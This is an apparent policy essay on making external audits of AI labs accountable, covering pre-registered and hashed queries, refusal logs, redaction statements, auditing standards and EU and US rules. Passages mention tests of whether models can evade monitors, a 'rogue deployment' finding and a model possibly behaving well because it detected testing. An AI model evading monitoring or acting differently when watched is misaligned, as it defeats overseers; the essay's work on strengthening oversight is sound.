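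*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discloses that the researchers registered one analysis a day after computing its result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. They have withdrawn the document. A registry that independently dated the plan would have exposed the error even if they had not disclosed it.

### Registering an AI audit

Suppose an evaluator writes out all 100 queries in the earlier example before discussing scope with the lab, giving each one a number, a method and a scoring rule. The list should include queries that the evaluator expects the lab to refuse. Describing a contentious query takes only minutes, however long it would take to prepare, so the evaluator loses little by listing it. An evaluator that badly wants to be invited back may still leave such queries out.

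The evaluator then deposits the list with a registry that neither side controls. Only after that does the lab see any queries. It approves, changes or refuses each one, and the evaluator adds the decision and its date to the record. The final report accounts for every number on the list. Here are five invented entries:

| Query | Registered as | What happened | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
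| 14 | Full text | The lab approved it | The result |
| 31 | Hash only | The lab approved the subject without seeing the prompts | The result, with the text now or at a set later date |
| 52 | Full text | The lab limited it to the public model | The result, both versions of the query and the date of the change |
| 77 | Hash only | The lab refused the subject | No result, and the third party's confirmation of what the test was |
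| 101 | Amendment, after query 14 had run | The lab approved it | The result, marked as a follow-up |

Finally, someone who works for neither the evaluator nor the lab compares the report with the list. The COMPare results suggest that without this step, reports will omit listed entries and few readers will notice.

The registry should name the lab from the start, so that the audit is visible even if no report follows. If a public entry had been made on the first day of METR's exercise with four companies, no company could have withdrawn unnoticed, though some of the four might then have declined to take part.

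Counting abandoned audits also stops a developer from repeating audits until one passes. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a useless system. A developer who commissions 20 independent audits of that system has a 64% chance of passing at least once. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, gives all the audits a shared allowance for error. Every audit that starts uses part of the allowance, even if nobody finishes it. If 20 audits shared an allowance of 5% equally, each could have only a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing the system.

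### How to register a secret test

If an evaluator publishes its test prompts in advance, the lab could train on them. The evaluator can instead publish a hash of each prompt, which is a fingerprint computed from the text. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Even a small change to the text produces a different hash, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no known way to calculate the text from the hash or to write a different text with the same hash. When the evaluator later reveals the prompt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the wording hasn't changed.

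Short prompts need extra protection, because a lab can guess them. If it suspects that a test covers a particular nerve agent, it can hash a million likely wordings in seconds and look for a match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the prompt before hashing it, then revealing the string when it reveals the prompt.

A hash also needs a reliable date. The PRML software sends the hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. According to Manifund, this proves that someone fixed the criteria before the test, but not that the result is correct.

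Each query should have its own hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI models change during long coding sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents. Six of the documents had their author line replaced with a placeholder for anonymous peer review, and those copies no longer matched their hashes. Hashes are meant to detect any change, but this could cause trouble in an audit. If one hash covered all 100 queries and the evaluator later had to redact one dangerous prompt, readers could no longer verify the other 99.

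Hashes alone do not stop an evaluator from cheating. It could register ten secret tests and reveal only the seven that support its conclusion, or register two opposite predictions and reveal whichever came true. The evaluator should also deposit the full text of everything it registers with a third party, which can count the tests and confirm what any unrevealed ones contained. The third party needs good security because it will hold a collection of dangerous prompts.

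### What a fixed plan can miss

Registration is much less useful if the evaluator negotiated the scope before registering. If the lab has ruled out its internal models, the report can cover every registered query and still omit the most dangerous system. The academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election pre-registered only experiments that Meta would allow.

A lab might refuse to deal with an evaluator who publishes a list of demands before the first meeting. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing only hashes of the demands at first and revealing the text with the final report.

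A harder problem is that outsiders often know too little at the start to write a good list. No plan could have named the vulnerabilities that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring systems, because nobody knew about them beforehand. METR could instead have registered which systems it would attack, how long it would spend, and how serious a weakness had to be for the report to include it. Registering these terms leaves the evaluator free to explore but still lets readers check whether the lab later withdrew a system from the exercise.

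The evaluator can add new questions as dated amendments. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the researchers numbered their planned changes and recorded what they knew at the time of each one. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) has a stricter rule. Anyone proposing a change must declare whether they have already seen the relevant results. If they have, they must report the results under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose the registered pass mark is 90%, a model scores 88%, and the evaluator then excludes some ambiguous questions, which raises the score to 91%. The report would give both scores, so readers could decide whether the exclusion was fair.

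Adding a question after pre-registration weakens the evidence for some findings more than others. If an evaluator tries 20 ways of counting errors and reports the highest rate, that rate is probably too high, and the evaluator should check it with a fresh test. But if the evaluator finds a way to switch off the monitoring system, the flaw is real whether or not anyone planned to look for it.

The lab can also use an announced plan to prepare. Suppose 20 of the 100 queries would expose problems, and the evaluator shows the lab 80 queries and keeps a random 20 sealed until they run. On average, 16 of the problems will be among the announced queries and 4 among the sealed ones. If the lab trains its model to pass the announced queries and changes nothing else, the evaluator will find no problems in the 80 and about 4 in the 20, and will see from the difference what the lab did. If the lab has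 repaired the underlying weakness, the model will do well on the sealed queries too, and the preparation will have improved it.

The choice must be random, because an evaluator who sealed its hardest queries would find a difference even if the lab had done nothing. A reserve of 20 is large enough for this example, since it has less than a 1% chance of containing none of the 20 problems. If only one query in 100 would reveal a problem, a reserve of 20 would contain no such query four times out of five.

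The lab still has to agree to run tests it hasn't seen. Google did so in its double-blind trial, and another lab could accept a sealed reserve of queries with limits on cost and on what data may leave its systems. If the lab refused, the report would list 20 queries without results, and the third party could confirm that the evaluator had written them before the refusal.

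## What does publishing refusals and redactions achieve?

Pre-registration shows readers which queries an evaluator meant to run. A refusal log shows which of those queries the lab changed, refused or left unanswered, and why. Even a count of these queries, without further detail, lets readers work out how far off the audit's result could be.

In the earlier example, 77 of 100 queries ran and revealed 5 problems. The true rate is therefore between 5%, if none of the 23 refused queries would have revealed a problem, and 28%, if all of them would have.

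In general, if an evaluator proposes N queries, the lab refuses r of them, and k of the rest reveal a problem, the true rate is between k/N and (k + r)/N. The width of this range is r/N, the share of queries that the lab refused, regardless of the results. If the 77 queries had revealed no problems, the range would have been 0% to 23%, which is just as wide. Repeating those queries more carefully wouldn't narrow the range. Only information about the refused queries can do that, so the width is a fair measure of how much information the reader loses because of the refusals.

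How much the refusals matter depends on the customer's decision. A customer who would accept any rate below 30% can still buy the system, but one whose limit is 10% can't tell whether the system meets it.

If customers assume the worst and judge the lab by the top of the range, the lab gains nothing by refusing a query that would reveal a problem, because the query counts against it either way. Refusing harmless queries hurts the lab. In the example, it could have lowered the top of the range from 28% to 20% by allowing the 8 harmless queries it refused. Publishing refusals therefore restores some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman described with boxes of apples. But customers who look only at the 6.5% put no such pressure on the lab, and people in disclosure experiments have often been too trusting in this way.

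The range is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the system has any flaw bad enough to stop its release, because a single refusal can leave that question unanswered. They need to know which queries the lab refused as well as how many.

### When does a reason narrow the range?

Even when a lab's reason for refusing is sincere, readers may learn nothing from it about the missing answers. For example, a lab might refuse ten queries to protect users' private conversations. If the model behaves worst in those conversations, the refused queries are more likely than most to reveal a problem. Readers can use the lab's reason to narrow the range of possible answers only if the reason is unrelated to what the queries would have found.

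Such reasons do exist. Suppose the evaluator assigned its queries to days at random, and a power cut stopped 8 of the 23 missing ones from running. Those 8 are a random sample of the list, so they should contain problems at about the same rate as the other 92. The other 92 contain between 5 and 20 problems, or 5.4% to 21.7%, which is also a reasonable range for the whole list, allowing for chance.

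A substitute query can do more than a reason for refusing, because it supplies an answer. If the lab won't let the evaluator read conversations but agrees to run the evaluator's code and return totals, the evaluator may learn what it needed. Suppose this settles 10 of the 23 refusals and reveals 3 more problems. The evaluator has now found 8 problems, 13 queries remain unanswered, and the range narrows to between 8% and 21%. This works only if the substitute catches the same problems the original query would have caught.

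### What financial auditors must do

Financial auditors also depend on the company they audit for evidence. Its managers might stop them from watching a warehouse stock count or asking customers to confirm what they owe. The *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out what the auditors must do next. Britain uses the Financial Reporting Council's edition, *ISA (UK) 705* (2025).

If the limit is likely to affect the auditor's opinion, the auditor must first ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. As with the substitute above, a refusal doesn't count as a limitation if the auditor can get the evidence through another procedure. Under the standard, a limit imposed by management may also affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud.

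If there is no other way to check the figures, the auditor has to judge how much damage an undetected error could do. Suppose a company reports £100 million of assets, and its auditor can't check £8 million of stock in one warehouse. An error there could matter to investors but wouldn't undermine the accounts as a whole, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the unchecked stock. If the auditor can't check £60 million of assets, a qualification is too weak. The auditor must withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise issue a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that it can't give one.

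Before withdrawing, an auditor must tell the board about any errors it has found that would have changed its opinion, and it may also have a duty to inform regulators or the company's owners. If the work is nearly finished, the auditor may publish a disclaimer explaining the limitation and then withdraw.

US rules are more direct about limits imposed by the client. *AS 3105* (2017), from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, states that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. The auditor also may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to concern what might be wrong with the accounts. The client cannot explain the limitation in its notes to the accounts either, since describing the scope is the auditor's job.

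The rule on wording would improve many AI reports. A customer who reads "We did not run two of the planned tests" could take it for a scheduling matter. If the report instead said "We found no dangerous abilities, except for any that tests of attacks on computer networks might have revealed", the customer would know which dangerous abilities the evaluation could have missed.

Another auditing rule is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Under the international standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report. The auditor must also normally leave out the discussion of key audit matters, because it could make the rest of the accounts look more credible than they are. Under such a rule, an AI evaluator could not decline to judge a model overall and then list the tests it had passed. That would be too strict,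 because a single test result is often useful by itself. But such a list could also make the model look better than it is, so the evaluator should at least state before the list that it has made no overall judgement.

Readers can judge the size of a gap more easily in a financial audit than in an AI evaluation, because a balance sheet lists what the company claims to own, with a value for each kind of asset. If the auditor couldn't check a warehouse, readers can see that it holds, say, 8% of the total. There is no such list of the ways an AI system could go wrong. Pre-registration gives readers a list to compare with the results, but it includes only what the evaluator thought of and doesn't show how much each item matters.

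### Do investors and lenders care?

Research on market reactions mostly concerns other kinds of audit warning. Peter Dodd and colleagues found in 1984 that US share prices reacted little to news of qualified opinions, most of which concerned uncertainties such as lawsuits, possibly because investors already knew about the trouble. Peter Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that lenders offered US companies worse terms after an auditor issued a modified opinion. Neither study isolates the effect of a company refusing access, and companies that receive warnings are often already in difficulty.

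Direct evidence is scarce in the United States because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because the audit's scope was limited. Most companies will therefore give the auditor access before the report is due, so investors rarely get the chance to react to a disclaimer or qualification. By contrast, an AI lab can still sell its model after its evaluator issues a disclaimer. The success of scope rules in accounting is therefore weak evidence that publishing refusals would be enough by itself in AI.

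### A public log of research on health records

OpenSAFELY, which Ben Goldacre of the COMPare project helped to found in 2020, lets researchers analyse the health records of tens of millions of people in England without seeing them. Researchers write their code on dummy data. The system then runs it in the data centres that hold the records, and staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them. A public website logs the code that each project runs on the records. Researchers can keep the code itself private for a while but must eventually publish it.

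A public log of analyses makes some kinds of selective reporting much harder. A researcher who tries an analysis in twenty ways and publishes one leaves a record of the other nineteen. Outsiders can also spot a project that ran its analysis and never reported a result. The system creates the log automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to include an entry that others might object to.

The log doesn't show which projects NHS England rejected or why, however. NHS England has to approve a project before any of its code can run on the records, and the public list includes only approved projects. Vivli, the platform for drug trial data, has nearly the opposite record, with a list of refused proposals and reasons but no log of the code that ran. An AI audit would need both kinds of record, because a lab can refuse a query and an evaluator can drop a result.

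### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

AI evaluators have started to publish statements that resemble an auditor's. In its report on four AI companies, for example, METR included a redaction summary statement to assure readers that no redaction was important to the conclusions except where noted. METR calls a statement with exceptions "qualified", as auditors do.

The value of this statement depends on the conclusions it covers. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. A reader who trusts METR can infer that the redacted material would not have changed either part of that conclusion. This assurance is quite valuable because METR had seen material that readers had not.

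But the statement doesn't help with questions that METR wasn't trying to answer. An insurer might want to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring. METR tried not to invite such comparisons, so a redacted detail could be decisive for the insurer and still count as unimportant. The statement also covers only "participating companies", so it would still be true if a fifth company had joined the exercise and silently withdrawn. There is no sign that this happened.

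Readers also have to rely on METR's judgement of what is important, which METR called subjective. Cotra objects to this kind of reliance because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Publishing the number of redactions and the subject of each would let readers form at least a rough view of their own. METR moved in that direction in its later report on Anthropic, which described in general terms every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

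### What readers can infer from a declined attestation

Apollo Research negotiated different rights at OpenAI. It calls them "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let Apollo list questions it couldn't assess and report that OpenAI declined to provide a company attestation. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

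A declined attestation may mean very little, even if it sounds damning. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, and that stories like this are true 70% of the time. If the story is true, OpenAI declines to confirm it in 60% of cases. If it is false, OpenAI always declines, because it can't honestly confirm it. With these invented figures, a refusal lowers the chance that the story is true from 70% to 58%.

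Now suppose that when a story is false, OpenAI proves it wrong 80% of the time, for example by showing Apollo the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and offers no such proof, the chance that the story is true rises to 88%. So an evaluator who reports a declined attestation should also report whether the lab denied the fact and what evidence it gave. Apollo's readers will have less information, because Apollo can't repeat what the engineer told it. They will learn only that something about a subject remains unconfirmed and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

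The list of unassessed questions is easier to interpret. Apollo had planned to cover training, testing, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning. If it can examine only one part of one model's training, it will have little or nothing to report on the other three areas. Readers could then treat its report as a qualified opinion on training and a disclaimer of opinion on the rest, even if the headline is reassuring.

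Apollo Research has declined to give an opinion before. Its *Scheming research* lists the models it has tested, and the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reads "We declined to provide any formal assessment" but gives no reason. Anthropic might have limited the work, Apollo might have run short of time, or the model might have detected that it was being tested and behaved unusually well. These explanations have very different implications, and a financial auditor would have had to give the reason in the same report.

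Transluce has come closest to promising a full refusal log. It will report what access it requested from OpenAI during its pilot, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Because the report will include approved requests, readers can work out what share OpenAI declined. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with another evaluator's. The pilot began only in December 2026, so it is too early to know how specific the report will be.

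### A sample log

Here is what a log might look like for an invented audit of how well a lab monitors its AI agents:

| Query type | Stage | Lab's reason | Substitute offered | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: can the strongest internal model evade the monitor? | Scope | Security of the model | The same test on the public model | No conclusion about the internal model |
| Data request: agents' logs for October | Query approval | Users' privacy | The lab ran the evaluator's code and returned totals | None, because the totals answered the question |
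| Interview: the engineer who maintains the monitor | Query approval | Busy until 1 March | Written answers from a manager | The evaluator could not check how staff handle alerts |
| Company attestation: did the monitor run without a break in October? | Clearing results | None given, and no denial | None | The conclusion excludes the possible effects of a gap |
| Publication: the share of attacks that the monitor missed | Publication | Attackers could use the figure | A range of 10% to 30% | Unchanged, but readers can't check the exact figure |

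The evaluator should write the last column, as the PCAOB makes the auditor responsible for describing the scope of a financial audit. The lab can attach a reply if it thinks an entry is unfair.

The second entry belongs in the log, even though it did no harm, because it shows that the lab found a way to protect privacy without blocking the question. If the lab later refuses a similar request on privacy grounds, readers can ask why the same solution wouldn't work again. The date in the third entry also lets readers check the lab's original explanation, which looks weaker if the engineer is still too busy in April.

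The fourth entry is a neutral question, so the log doesn't repeat an unproven allegation, and the person who raised it gets some protection. But when an evaluator asks for an attestation only after hearing something alarming, the lab learns that somebody talked. If only a few approved employees may speak to the evaluator, the lab can probably guess who. It would be safer to request attestations on a standard list of facts, whether or not anyone has mentioned them.

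### How a log can mislead

The most dangerous failure happens when the evaluator changes a query before anyone logs it. Suppose a lab employee tells the evaluator by phone that the lab would never approve a certain query but would probably accept a milder version. The evaluator sends the milder version, and the lab approves it. In the 100-query example, if the evaluator softens the 15 revealing queries this way and the new versions find nothing, the log will show 92 queries run, 5 problems and 8 refusals. Readers will calculate that the true rate is between 5% and 13%, when it is 20% for the original list. An evaluator can prevent this by registering its queries before first talking to the lab and logging every later change to their wording.

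Vague reasons do less damage, because the range from 5% to 28% remains valid even if the lab gives no reasons, but they prevent readers from narrowing it. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as the only reason for all its redactions in METR's report. That may well be true each time, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish a trivial redaction from an important one. A better entry would state the kind of harm the lab fears and the date when the risk should have passed.

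If a lab can leave an audit without anyone knowing, it can keep both the report and the log of refusals and redactions from being published. The audits with the most refusals may then be the ones that never appear, and the published logs would make the industry look more cooperative than it is. Registering each audit publicly when it starts would show which ones are missing.

Evaluators may also be afraid to use the rights they have, and METR has admitted to some caution about contesting redactions. Apollo has been more willing to object. According to EconoTimes, even before it complained about the narrower scope, it had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling the complaint a "mischaracterization" of the initial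 access and expressing disappointment at an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued.

Chen has a point about timing. A lab's first offer in a negotiation may look like a refusal, and an evaluator who publishes it at once may record a position that the lab would have changed a week later. A log could mark such entries as pending and publish them after a fixed period. But an evaluator less confident than Apollo might read Chen's reply and decide to keep its next complaint private.

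Financial auditors are also tempted to let a client's refusal pass, since the companies they audit pay them. The standard protects them by requiring them to qualify their opinion in such cases, so they can tell an angry client that they have no choice. Apollo has the right to mention a declined attestation but no duty to, so if its report mentions none, readers can't be sure whether OpenAI confirmed everything or Apollo let a refusal pass. If every evaluator had to log every refusal, an empty log would mean there were no refusals, and logging one would no longer look hostile.

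Publishing a refusal or redaction can itself reveal a secret. If a lab refuses to answer whether its models can train their successors without human help, a competitor may conclude that they can. Repeated audits make the problem worse. If the lab answers "no" in March, June and September but refuses in December, competitors will probably infer that its models have gained the ability since September. Refusals and redactions can also help attackers by showing which part of a monitoring system the lab didn't want anyone to test.

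An evaluator can handle most of this by publishing less detail, or publishing it later. It could publish only the number of refusals at each stage and a broad subject for each, and deposit the full log with a body that can keep it confidential. The OpenAI board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings could also receive a full log. Readers of the short version couldn't judge the reasons for individual refusals, but a count of 23 refusals still gives them the range from 5% to 28%.

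## Who else could decide a disputed query, and on what grounds?

A refusal log can show readers that 23 queries went unanswered, but it doesn't give them the answers. They can get those only if someone other than the lab can order it to run a query it would rather refuse. Some of the lab's reasons for refusing may be good, so that person needs to know what each reason can justify.

### What does each reason justify?

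For each reason, we can look for the mildest restriction that would prevent the harm the lab fears.

The most serious concern is the model's security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists seven dangers of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. An evaluator who can only send prompts can do much less harm than one with a copy of the weights. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), however, even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size.

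The usual safeguards are accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. These restrict how evaluators work without restricting what they may conclude. If a test would expose the weights and no safer version exists, the lab is right to refuse it but has no security reason to hide the refusal.

Some results are dangerous to publish. If a model produces a workable recipe for a nerve agent, the evaluator should permanently leave the recipe out of the report but can still report that the model produced one. If the evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, the lab can usually fix the safeguard, so a short delay in publication may be enough.

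Privacy justifies limiting who can read users' conversations and what leaves the lab's computers. It rarely justifies refusing a query, because it can often be answered with totals.

Disputes over trade secrets are harder to decide, because the secret may be the finding itself. A trade secret can justify redacting the public version and showing the full one to only a few people. Most secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so a redaction should have an end date.

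Cost is a constraint for a busy lab. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Cost can justify capping the number of queries, but not letting the lab choose which ones to drop. A lab that can handle only 77 of 100 queries can let the evaluator choose the 77, or draw them at random.

A lab that thinks a finding is wrong needs time to comment and a right to publish its reply. Kalkar and colleagues would send unresolved technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work, and keep the disagreement visible in the record.

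| Lab's reason | What it can justify | What the public can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Secure handling, or an open refusal if no safe version exists | That the lab refused, and the general subject |
| Hazardous information | Redaction of the dangerous detail, or delay while the lab fixes a flaw | The finding in general terms |
| User privacy | Secure handling, and totals in place of records | The totals |
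| Trade secrets | Redaction with an end date | The conclusion, and whether it depends on the missing material |
| Cost | A cap on the number of tests | Which tests did not run |
| Factual error | Correction, or a published reply | Both sides of the dispute |

None of these reasons supports a secret veto. The closest to an exception is a refusal that would itself reveal a secret. Even then, the lab needs to hide the query's subject from competitors and attackers, but not from a regulator, and it doesn't need to hide from the public that it refused a query.

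### Would labs grant less access?

Labs can also argue that, because most audits are voluntary, a lab that can't control what an evaluator publishes may show the evaluator less. Kalkar and colleagues accept that too little protection for confidential information would deter companies from granting access, while too much would let them suppress findings. They report no consensus on how much protection to give.

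This argument is strongest for information that only the lab can supply. METR could not have estimated from outside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But wider access isn't always more informative if the lab controls its use. Suppose a lab that can no longer choose which of 100 queries to allow responds by allowing only 40, drawn at random. On average these will reveal 8 problems, a rate of 20%, though the rate in a single draw will typically differ from that by about five percentage points. The 77 queries in the earlier example gave a rate of 6.5%. The 40 random queries are therefore better for estimating the rate, but they may not be better for a reader who needs to know about one particular danger.

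Between 2025 and late 2026, labs gave up vetoes while granting some evaluators deeper access, which also counts against the simplest version of the argument. Public pressure may explain both changes, so labs might behave differently once the pressure eases.

A lab that has the right to redact a report may still restrict the investigators' access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

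A lab can threaten to withdraw access only while access is voluntary. European law has already removed that choice from some online platforms.

### A regulator between the researcher and the platform

Outside researchers used to depend on platforms' voluntary schemes for non-public data, which limited what they could study, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán is the media regulator in Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now lets regulators like this one order access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

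Under Article 40 of the Act, a researcher applies to the regulator in the platform's home country, either directly or through the regulator in the researcher's own country. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data to study risks to the EU as a whole, that they can keep it safe, and that they will publish their results free of charge.

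The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) normally gives the regulator 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. The request sets a date and the conditions of access. The platform may suggest conditions, but the regulator decides them after considering security, trade secrets and users' privacy.

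The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must also propose an alternative. If the platform claims a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated the claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. Commercial considerations may change how the researcher gets the data, but they don't automatically justify refusal.

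A platform that loses has five working days to ask for mediation. The regulator may decline to take part, the platform pays all the costs, and the outcome doesn't bind the regulator.

These rules address several of the problems in Meta's 2020 election project. Meta told one team that it could not have data on who followed whom. The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include "relationship networks" and records of changes to moderation systems, which might have alerted the academics to Facebook's emergency measures. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, so researchers no longer have to guess what exists, and researchers may also request data that is not in the catalogue. Platforms can restrict the software researchers use only if the regulator's request includes that restriction, so they have no general right to approve code.

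The regulator must publish an overview of each request it sends, listing the topic, platform, data and conditions, and must update it if anything changes. The overview is therefore a partial record of refusals, because readers can see when a platform's objection led to narrower data.

### How has Article 40 worked so far?

This process has little track record. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. A guide by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq described the Irish process as being at "a very early stage", with the first reasoned request still to come. It also warned that platforms may be able to appeal requests under Irish law, which could add to the delay.

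Even without an appeal, the procedure is slow for AI. The first decision can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks. A dispute over changes can take up to 30 more days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. The platform then has five working days to request mediation, which may take another 20 to begin. That adds up to about 25 weeks before mediation starts. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so a lab could have released two or three newer models by then.

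A platform may also comply narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. A regulator can overrule such a platform, but only if it understands the platform's systems well enough to know what other data it holds.

Regulators have some means of enforcement. The Commission has fined X under the Act, in a decision that covered the platform's duty to give researchers public data. Researchers apply to the platform itself for that kind of data, so the case suggests that a company may not meet this duty when it is the first to decide on requests.

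Article 40 will soon cover an AI lab, OpenAI. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, and *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* (Pinsent Masons) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the label is odd, but the Act has no category for AI services and ChatGPT includes search functions.

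A researcher could then ask a regulator to obtain data on, for example, how often ChatGPT gives users false information about voting. Article 40 will probably be much less useful to an evaluator who wants to attack the monitoring of an unreleased model, because it covers data about a public service and its risks in the EU.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Another European law, the AI Act, covers the models themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check whether its developer is complying with the law or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able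 to enforce these rules since August 2026.

No evaluator's contract gives such strong rights of access, but the Commission decides what to investigate. An outside evaluator whose query is refused can't require the Commission to run it, though a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a risk. Officials must also protect trade secrets, and Article 92 doesn't require them to publish what they find. The Commission could therefore force a lab to fix a problem found in an evaluation without the public learning about it.

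The Act's code of practice for these models also asks companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal information to full access to the model's internal workings. Without an agreed definition, the lab first decides what is appropriate, and an evaluator who disagrees has little basis for an objection. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is unclear whether that was appropriate.

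### The White House accord

The American approach leaves more to AI companies, which made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord of September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

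So the companies will have hired their auditors a month before those standards are due. Neither deadline settles what an auditor can examine, who decides a disputed query, or what the public can read. A clear date is still useful, because anyone can check in January whether each company has an auditor. It would be more useful if the companies also had to publish the auditor's terms.

Kalkar and colleagues fear this kind of self-regulation will degrade outside evaluation. They compare it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors then relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

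### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

A large experiment tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have a private firm audit their pollution each year, and they normally chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

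For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the usual system.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

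This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A lab that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Auditors in Gujarat gave false answers to standard questions, but oversight can be selective even when every answer is true. Plants could not claim trade secrecy to keep auditors away from their worst chimneys, as an AI lab might to avoid a query. A second team can also remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can check a judgement about whether a lab supervises its AI agents well. Assigning and paying AI evaluators independently would make them more willing to ask hard questions and report refusals, but someone would still have to decide whether the lab must answer.

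### Bodies that could overrule a lab

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the nonprofit AVERI, would discourage labs from refusing queries without forcing them to accept any. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible.

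A lab that refused deep access could therefore receive only a low level, which customers could see. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. But the levels will pressure labs only if customers care about them, and customers can't learn from a single label which question went unanswered.

Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that assess AI systems, to record a plan before testing begins. An oversight body would judge whether each plan's information requests are proportionate. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

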